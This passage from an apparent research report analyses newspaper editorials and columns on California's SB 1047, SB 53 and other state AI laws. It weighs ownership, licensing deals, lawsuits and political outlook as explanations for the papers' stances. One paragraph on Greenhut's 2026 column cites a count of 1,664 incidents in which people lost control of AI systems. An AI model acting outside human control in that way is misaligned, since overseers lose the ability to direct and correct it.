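No editorial opposing SB 1047 was found in full, so the only opposing newspaper article available for the same comparison is a signed column. Greenhut wrote it in September 2024, while the bill awaited Newsom's signature or veto, and R Street republished it as *Lawmakers think they are smart enough to control AI*.

Greenhut was explicit about his connection with the campaign. He told readers that some technology groups, "including my employer, the R Street Institute", had asked Newsom for a veto. He then quoted three sentences from the coalition's letter, ending with its statement that nobody had yet used an AI model to cause mass casualties.

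Other parts of the column match the wider campaign. Greenhut warned, as Lofgren and OpenAI had, that AI companies could easily move elsewhere. He quoted Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute as saying that if the models were truly dangerous, regulating them was a job for the federal government. That was OpenAI's main point too, though Rinehart doubted that the danger was real.

Greenhut also claimed the bill would place "particular burdens" on startups, although its cost thresholds exempted nearly all of them. Andreessen Horowitz and the U.S. Chamber had raised similar fears about small businesses. Shared mistakes can reveal a common source, but too many opponents made this one to tell where Greenhut got it.

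Much of Greenhut's column was his own work. He described watching legislators in another state pass around vaping devices that they seemed not to understand, and argued that legislators would do no better with AI. He quoted Jim Wood, a California legislator who admitted knowing "very little" about AI before voting for the bill. Greenhut also made a mistake that was not in the letter. He wrote that amendments had removed provisions exposing companies to lawsuits by the attorney general, but the final bill still let the attorney general sue.

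Greenhut worked for an organization that had signed the letter, but he still wrote most of this column in his own way and left out many of the letter's points, including its complaints about cloud prices and European regulation. Because a writer closely connected to one side can still add a great deal, the original material in the Los Angeles Times editorial does not prove that its board was independent of the campaign for the bill.

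### Steven Greenhut's roles

Greenhut was R Street's Western region director. According to his R Street Institute biography, *Steven Greenhut*, his duties included writing op-eds, testifying to legislators and working with coalitions to move state and local policy "in a free-market direction". He also wrote weekly for the Southern California News Group's 11 newspapers, according to the biography.

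Greenhut was a senior editorial writer and columnist at the Orange County Register from 1998 to 2009, according to the hiring announcement *R Street taps Steven Greenhut as western region director*. He later ran a news service covering Sacramento and wrote a column for The San Diego Union-Tribune.

His R Street biography does not mention a seat on the news group's editorial board, but a short biography could easily omit one. Searches neither confirmed nor ruled it out. The author's note at the end of his newspaper columns would be a good place to check. If he did have a seat in 2024, he would have been a link between the news group's editorials on AI and R Street's lobbying, but that would not show that he wrote any particular editorial or decided its position.

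The question matters because of Greenhut's American Spectator article after the veto. He quoted the coalition's letter again, attributing it to "prominent tech groups". The article identified him as an R Street director but did not repeat that R Street had signed the letter. He then cited the Southern California News Group's editorial in support of laws on "actual problems". Readers would have seen Greenhut, the technology groups and a newspaper chain as three apparently separate authorities, although Greenhut worked for one of the groups and wrote for the chain.

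Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) also called the document a "tech industry letter", so describing the signers as technology groups was not unusual. The coalition said it came "from across the ideological spectrum". Both descriptions are partly true, since the signers included think tanks as well as trade and business groups, but "tech industry" makes their interest in the bill much clearer.

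Two years later, on September 18, 2026, the Register published another Greenhut column about AI, *Terminators aren't coming for us yet, so chill over AI*. The libertarian magazine Reason ran the same column a week later as *Is AI going to wipe out humanity?* (2026), and R Street posted the opening on its website, so someone counting articles could count one opinion three times.

In the column, Greenhut linked to a Register editorial published four days earlier, whose headline warned that California's new technology laws threatened innovation and free speech. The link appeared in his discussion of measures to protect children and make chatbots disclose information. He expected these measures to produce lawsuits over vague language and protect large companies from startups. Here the editorial came first, so it could have influenced the column, or Greenhut and the newspaper may simply have shared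 a free-market view of regulation.

The Register's editorial makes the news group's reported position in 2024 more puzzling, although the editorial was not about frontier laws. If the board had generally favored laws on actual problems, laws about children and chatbots would seem to qualify. The 2026 headline suggests that the Register does not support a law just because it addresses a present problem.

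Greenhut's emphasis had also changed. In 2024 he called the catastrophe that legislators feared "fictional". In 2026 he cited a British research group's count of 1,664 real incidents that year in which people had lost control of AI systems, and compared its report to a scene from a *Terminator* film. He still opposed regulation, but now mainly because he thought governments could not control systems that even their makers did not understand. He had made that argument in 2024 too, and evidence of danger weakens it much less than it weakens the claim that the danger is imaginary.

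### Meetings, lobbying and political money

The best evidence of influence would be a record of who met an editorial board, what they gave it and what the board wrote afterward. In its endorsement of SB 1047, the Los Angeles Times board wrote that Wiener had talked to industry experts while developing the bill, but it did not say whether he, the sponsors or the companies had talked to the board.

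Lobbying reports would probably help less. They mainly cover attempts to influence public officials, so a company could report spending large sums on SB 1047 without revealing whether anyone had called a newspaper. Searches did not cover these reports or any public lists of visitors to editorial boards.

Political donors can also influence politicians without going through newspapers. After the veto, the blog Astral Codex Ten blamed wealthy opponents with connections to Newsom, above all the investor Ron Conway. Conway had given $200,000 to help Newsom defeat the 2021 recall, and apparently lobbied against SB 1047. But this explanation came from disappointed supporters of the bill who relied on anonymous sources, and the blog admitted that it did not fully understand why Conway opposed the bill.

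The searches also did not cover political spending in 2025 and 2026, including the campaign against Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor. Such spending would show how much companies and donors cared about state AI laws, but it would be evidence that they had influenced an editorial board only if the money could be connected to the newspaper or the people writing for it.

### How each side used favorable editorials

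Wiener's office made little use of the Los Angeles Times endorsement. Its press release on the bill's passage, a week after the editorial, did not mention the newspaper, though it promoted Bengio's op-ed, quoted the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and mentioned polls. Astral Codex Ten's list of major endorsements began with Elon Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA rather than the newspaper.

This choice made sense because opponents claimed that the bill would hurt innovation, and support from a famous AI researcher or a technology billionaire answered that claim more directly than a newspaper's support would. The opponents made a similar choice. To promote the coalition's letter, Chamber of Progress cited criticism from members of Congress, business groups and AI experts, but no newspapers.

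Tribune Content Agency distributed the editorial through ordinary syndication, and Government Technology, a publication for public officials, reprinted it as *California should lead AI regulation work* (2024). The reprint put the board's argument in front of people who might have to regulate AI in other states.

After the veto, both sides cited editorials to support their positions. Greenhut used the Southern California News Group's editorial to defend Newsom's approach. The Center for AI Policy cited the Financial Times's preference for federal rules while urging states to act. That preference could support either side, since OpenAI had drawn the opposite conclusion from it.

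None of this shows whether the editorials persuaded anyone. The Legislature passed SB 1047 a week after the Los Angeles Times endorsed it, but the bill had been advancing for months, and Newsom then vetoed it. Experiments that randomly assign people to read opinion articles could better show how much such articles change readers' minds, but the searches for this report did not cover them.

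## Do owners, business ties or political outlook explain the differences?

A board's usual attitude to regulation fits the known editorials better than its owner or business ties do, but there are too few editorials to show what caused any of them. Owners overhauled the opinion pages of The Washington Post and the Los Angeles Times in 2024 and 2025. No later editorial on state AI laws has been found from either paper. Business ties explain the least. Alden Global Capital's newspapers sued OpenAI over copyright, yet one of them, the Orange County Register, has since warned against California's new technology laws.

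| Newspaper | Owner at the time | Tie to AI companies | Usual outlook | Stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles Times | Patrick Soon-Shiong | Not checked | Liberal by reputation | For SB 1047 |
| The Economist | The Economist Group | Not checked | Free-market liberal | Reportedly against SB 1047 |
| Financial Times | Nikkei | Licensing agreement with OpenAI | Broadly pro-market | Rework SB 1047; national rules preferable |
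| Southern California News Group | Alden Global Capital | Lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft | Free-market | Unclear on SB 1047; favored laws on actual problems |
| The Seattle Times | Blethen family (majority) | Not checked | Not checked | Against the moratorium |
| Pittsburgh Post-Gazette | Block Communications | Not checked | Not checked | Against the moratorium |
| Bloomberg | Michael Bloomberg (majority) | Not checked | Not checked | One rule book for the country |
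| Denver Gazette | Philip Anschutz | Not checked | Conservative | Against Colorado's AI law; for Trump's order |
| Charleston City Paper | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Congress should regulate |
| The Washington Post | Jeff Bezos | Owner's Amazon shares; agreement with OpenAI | Free markets and personal liberties, since 2025 | No editorial found |
| Wall Street Journal | News Corp | Licensing agreement with OpenAI | Conservative, free-market | No editorial found |
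| The New York Times | Sulzberger family (control) | Lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft | Liberal | Not searched by name |

The entries on the Financial Times and News Corp agreements, the New York Times lawsuit, most of the owners and several of the political outlooks rely on general knowledge rather than searches. A paper marked "not checked" may well have a business tie.

### Jeff Bezos and The Washington Post

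In February 2025, before the fights over the moratorium, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, Bezos instructed the Post's opinion section to support free markets. He brought in a new opinion editor, Adam O'Neal, that summer. *‘Washington Post’ editorials omit a key disclosure* (Folkenflik, 2025) reports that many prominent columnists and contributors had left by then, some of them dismissed. The section therefore had largely new people by the time Newsom signed SB 53 in September.

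These changes would be a good test of an owner's influence if the Post had published editorials on frontier laws before and after them. Searches found none from either period.

It is also hard to say what Bezos's financial interests would lead the Post to write. He is Amazon's largest shareholder, and Amazon has invested in Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53. But Amazon also does business with OpenAI, which had warned California lawmakers about the bill. Washingtonian's *The Washington Post Loves Data Centers a Lot More Than Disclosing Jeff* (2026) describes OpenAI's multiyear, $138 billion commitment to Amazon's cloud services. An owner who wanted to help both Anthropic and OpenAI would have had no obvious position to impose on SB 53. Amazon's interest in SB 1047 was more direct, because that bill would have put duties on cloud companies.

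The business interest is much clearer on data centers. In June 2026, Amazon was spending about $60 billion on new ones in four states. Paul Farhi, a former Post reporter who wrote the Washingtonian article, could not find a Post editorial or opinion column from the previous six months that opposed data center construction. The opinion section argued that the country needed more data centers to strengthen the economy, compete with China and develop AI.

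Bezos's investments could explain that record, but so could an editor's sincere belief in free markets, unrelated to Amazon's share price. The Post's October 2025 editorials on small nuclear reactors and self-driving cars also fit both explanations. Amazon had bought a stake in a reactor company, and its self-driving car business, Zoox, had just named Washington as its next market, but a free-market board would probably have favored both technologies anyway.

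A proposed subsidy for Amazon's data centers would be a more revealing subject because the owner's interest would conflict with free-market principles. Neither Folkenflik nor Farhi reported such a case.

The Post ran the guest article against barring state AI laws after Bezos issued his instruction. Ruth Marcus, a former deputy editorial page editor, had objected that opposing viewpoints would no longer appear, but at least one did on this subject. However, a guest article doesn't represent the paper's own position, and this one may have run before O'Neal took over.

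### Who was left to write editorials at the Los Angeles Times?

Every member of the board that endorsed SB 1047 had left it by the time Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025. It is unclear whether anyone had replaced them.

A day after Mariel Garza resigned over Soon-Shiong's decision on the Harris endorsement, two more board members, Karin Klein and Robert Greene, who had won a Pulitzer Prize for editorial writing, announced that they were resigning over it too, according to ABC News' *Two more LA Times editorial board members resign after the paper withholds*. Soon-Shiong defended the decision as less divisive in a tumultuous election year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. Times owner’s decision not to endorse in presidential race sparks resignations* (2024).

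After the election he went further, announcing on November 13 that the paper would replace its editorial board, according to *Legacy media newspaper replaces editorial board over voter disconnect* (2024) in the conservative outlet The Blaze. He wanted the paper to carry views from across the political spectrum. Carla Hall, the board's last member, took her buyout three months later. She told Columbia Journalism Review that she cared particularly about covering homelessness, so even before she left, the board may have had nobody who followed AI closely.

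Soon-Shiong's ownership doesn't explain the 2024 endorsement. He owned the paper when it ran the editorial that August and is not known to have tried to stop it. His known interventions concerned the presidential election and the political balance of the opinion pages. They may still have affected what the paper published about AI, because a newspaper that has lost its editorial board is unlikely to endorse anything. If the Times published no editorial on SB 53, the loss of its writers would be a simpler explanation than Soon-Shiong's opinion of the bill.

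Some critics suspected a business motive. Chan, a former editorial page editor of the Times, wrote that many journalists had left the paper and another newsroom because they were uncomfortable with what they saw as the owners' efforts to please Trump. He noted that Soon-Shiong, who made his fortune in pharmaceuticals, would need Food and Drug Administration approval for his latest inventions. An owner in that position might prefer not to campaign for a state law that the White House disliked. But a possible motive isn't evidence that he acted on it, and none of the reports connects it with AI.

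The Los Angeles Times editorial board was also to stop writing about Trump, according to the Washington Examiner's *LA Times editorial board to stop writing about Trump after owner blocked*. If that rule had lasted and the paper had still had a board, it could hardly have published an editorial on the president's order against state AI laws.

Both newspapers lost subscribers over these decisions. Folkenflik reported that the Post had more than 300,000 digital cancellations after it dropped its Harris endorsement and another 75,000 after the changes to its opinion section. The Washington Examiner put the Times's losses at 20,000. Neither owner seems to have been trying to maximize his newspaper's short-term income, so the newspaper's own finances are a poor guide to the positions he would want it to take.

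### Do licensing agreements make a paper friendlier to AI companies?

Under an agreement announced in 2025, OpenAI pays the Post to display its articles and links when ChatGPT users ask about the news. The Financial Times and News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal, made agreements with OpenAI in spring 2024, before the vote on SB 1047. One simple theory is that publishers paid by OpenAI oppose regulating it.

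Of these three, only the Financial Times is known to have published an editorial on a frontier bill. It reportedly preferred federal rules, as OpenAI did in its letter to Wiener. But it also complained about vague rules, in a passage Omaar quoted, while OpenAI objected mainly to state oversight in its letter. The Economist apparently took a much harder line against SB 1047. If it had no such agreement, the paper with the weaker tie was more hostile to the bill, contrary to the theory's prediction.

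It is also hard to predict from the theory which laws a partner of OpenAI would oppose. A paper that followed the company's wishes would have opposed SB 1047 and later welcomed Illinois's SB 315. No editorial on SB 315 has turned up, so we can't check whether any paper followed this pattern.

A publisher that licenses articles to OpenAI would also have had little money at stake in these laws. A requirement to publish a safety plan would barely affect how much those articles are worth to OpenAI, and the fines under SB 53 are tiny for a company of its size. SB 1047's ban on risky releases could have cost OpenAI more, but a publisher would have lost money only if OpenAI had then cut its spending on news.

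### What if a paper suing OpenAI opposes regulating it?

By contrast, if lawsuits against AI companies shaped editorials, the papers that sued should have been more likely to welcome new laws on those companies. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and Alden's papers followed in April 2024.

The little evidence from Alden suggests otherwise. The Southern California News Group belonged to a company at odds with OpenAI when its editorial board, according to Greenhut, praised laws that dealt with actual problems, though the board's position on SB 1047 is unknown. The Register's September 2026 editorial shows hostility to regulation more clearly, but only its headline is known, and the laws it criticized were not about frontier models.

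A publisher can sue a company and still oppose regulating it. Copyright is a property right, and a board that believes in free markets may want courts to enforce property rights but not want legislators to decide how products are designed. If so, the lawsuit and the editorials follow from the same outlook. Suing may still have made Alden's papers less hostile to regulation than they would otherwise have been, but nobody could test that with only one chain.

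Alden's business interest is much clearer on copyright. Its shared 2025 editorial on AI training concerned nearly the same issue as the lawsuit. So a newspaper's commercial dispute may affect its editorials on that dispute without affecting its view of safety laws.

Even on copyright, a paper can take the publishers' side without suing anyone. The Post-Gazette, for example, complained that AI companies had used writers' work without payment. Nearly every newspaper has an interest in being paid for its articles, so that interest can't explain why papers disagreed about frontier laws.

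### Did the editorials disclose these ties?

No known editorial on a frontier law or federal preemption disclosed a business tie to an AI company, but this is weak evidence that newspapers concealed such ties. The Los Angeles Times endorsement disclosed none, but the paper may have had none. The Financial Times editorial is known only from quotations in two replies, which could easily have left out a disclosure. The Post-Gazette's one disclosure concerned a university ethics center, not an AI company.

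The Post's record on other subjects gives more reason for concern. Folkenflik found that in two weeks of October 2025 the paper published three editorials on matters in which Bezos or Amazon had an interest, without disclosing that interest. Two were the editorials on reactors and self-driving cars. The third defended Trump's demolition of the East Wing of the White House to make room for a ballroom that Amazon had helped to pay for. The paper added a disclosure to that editorial only after Bill Grueskin of Columbia's journalism school pointed out the omission, and it did not tell readers that it had changed the text.

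Farhi found the same problem the following year. A Post editorial of June 8, 2026, criticized politicians who opposed new data centers but did not disclose Bezos's interest. Farhi also had trouble finding any mention of the paper's agreement with OpenAI in opinion columns on generative AI, even those about ChatGPT. The Post's news reporters, by contrast, generally disclosed such connections.

Post spokesperson Olivia Petersen told Washingtonian that the paper aims to make Bezos's ownership clear in editorials that mention him or Amazon "in a meaningful way." Under that policy, an editorial on state AI laws could matter a great deal to Amazon without mentioning the company, and readers might get no disclosure.

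Disclosure would let readers judge whether a tie had influenced the board, though it would not settle the question. It would also make later comparisons much easier, because researchers could see which interests a paper had acknowledged.

### Does political outlook fit better?

The Los Angeles Times, which has a liberal reputation, endorsed SB 1047. The Economist, founded in 1843 to campaign for free trade, reportedly opposed it. The Denver Gazette, a conservative paper, disliked Colorado's law and hoped Congress would regulate lightly. Someone who knew only the papers' general views on regulation might have guessed all three positions.

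Predicting the boards' positions from their political outlook would have been riskier than it looks now. Many prominent Democrats opposed SB 1047, including Newsom, Pelosi and Lofgren, so a liberal board in California could have opposed it and still agreed with much of the party. Elon Musk, who is not a liberal, supported the bill. Outlook seems to predict newspapers' positions better than politicians', though with only three papers that may be luck.

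Views on states' rights explain the differences much less well. The Gazette welcomed federal pressure on Colorado, although a conservative board might be expected to defend the state's right to govern itself. The Los Angeles Times defended a California law but was content to see it replaced. In both editorials, the board first judged the particular rules, then favored the state or federal government according to what each was likely to do.

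The Post-Gazette came closest to valuing state authority for its own sake, because it wanted states to try out policies before the country adopted them. But it would be circular to call the board pro-regulation because of its AI editorial and then use that outlook to explain the editorial. A fair test would use its earlier editorials on subjects such as banking or pollution. The searches did not cover such editorials from the Pittsburgh, Seattle, Bloomberg or Charleston boards, so half the boards in the table with a known editorial can't be used to test whether political outlook explains their positions.

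The Wall Street Journal would be a useful addition. Poynter's *At this point, you have to ask* quotes a description of "Free markets, free people" as the informal tagline of the paper's conservative opinion pages. That outlook predicts opposition to SB 1047 but doesn't predict the Journal's view of the moratorium, which set free markets against states' rights.

### Why eight or nine papers cannot settle the question

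Readership explains the differences about as well as political outlook. The Economist, the Financial Times and Bloomberg have business readers across the country and abroad, and all three either opposed a state bill or wanted national rules. The Los Angeles Times, The Seattle Times and the Post-Gazette serve particular cities, and all three defended a state's power to act. A company operating in 50 states gains from uniform rules, while a Seattle resident may care more about Washington's law on fabricated images. The Denver Gazette is an exception among the local papers, but it had a Colorado law to object to.

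With so few cases, a trait can easily match the boards' positions perfectly by chance. Five boards clearly took a side on state regulation in the case before them: the Los Angeles Times, The Seattle Times and the Post-Gazette for it, and The Economist and the Denver Gazette against. Suppose each paper has a 50 percent chance of having a trait unrelated to AI, such as an editor whose surname has an even number of letters. That trait would separate the two groups perfectly one time in 16. With ten unrelated traits of this kind, the chance of at least one perfect match would be 48 percent.

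Two of the five editorials were about SB 1047, two about the moratorium and one about Colorado's rules on discrimination, so some of the differences in the table may reflect the question each board was answering. The Economist might have opposed the moratorium as well, and The Seattle Times might have opposed SB 1047. The sample is also skewed toward editorials that other writers quoted or that search engines could find.

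Comparing the Register and the Mercury News, two California papers owned by Alden, would be the best way to separate the explanations, but searches found no Mercury News editorial on SB 1047. The papers were on the same side of the lawsuit against OpenAI, but they have different boards, and the Mercury News serves Silicon Valley. If they had taken opposite positions on the bill, neither ownership nor the lawsuit could explain the difference. If they had agreed, the report would still need to establish whether each board reached its own decision or both printed a text from Alden.
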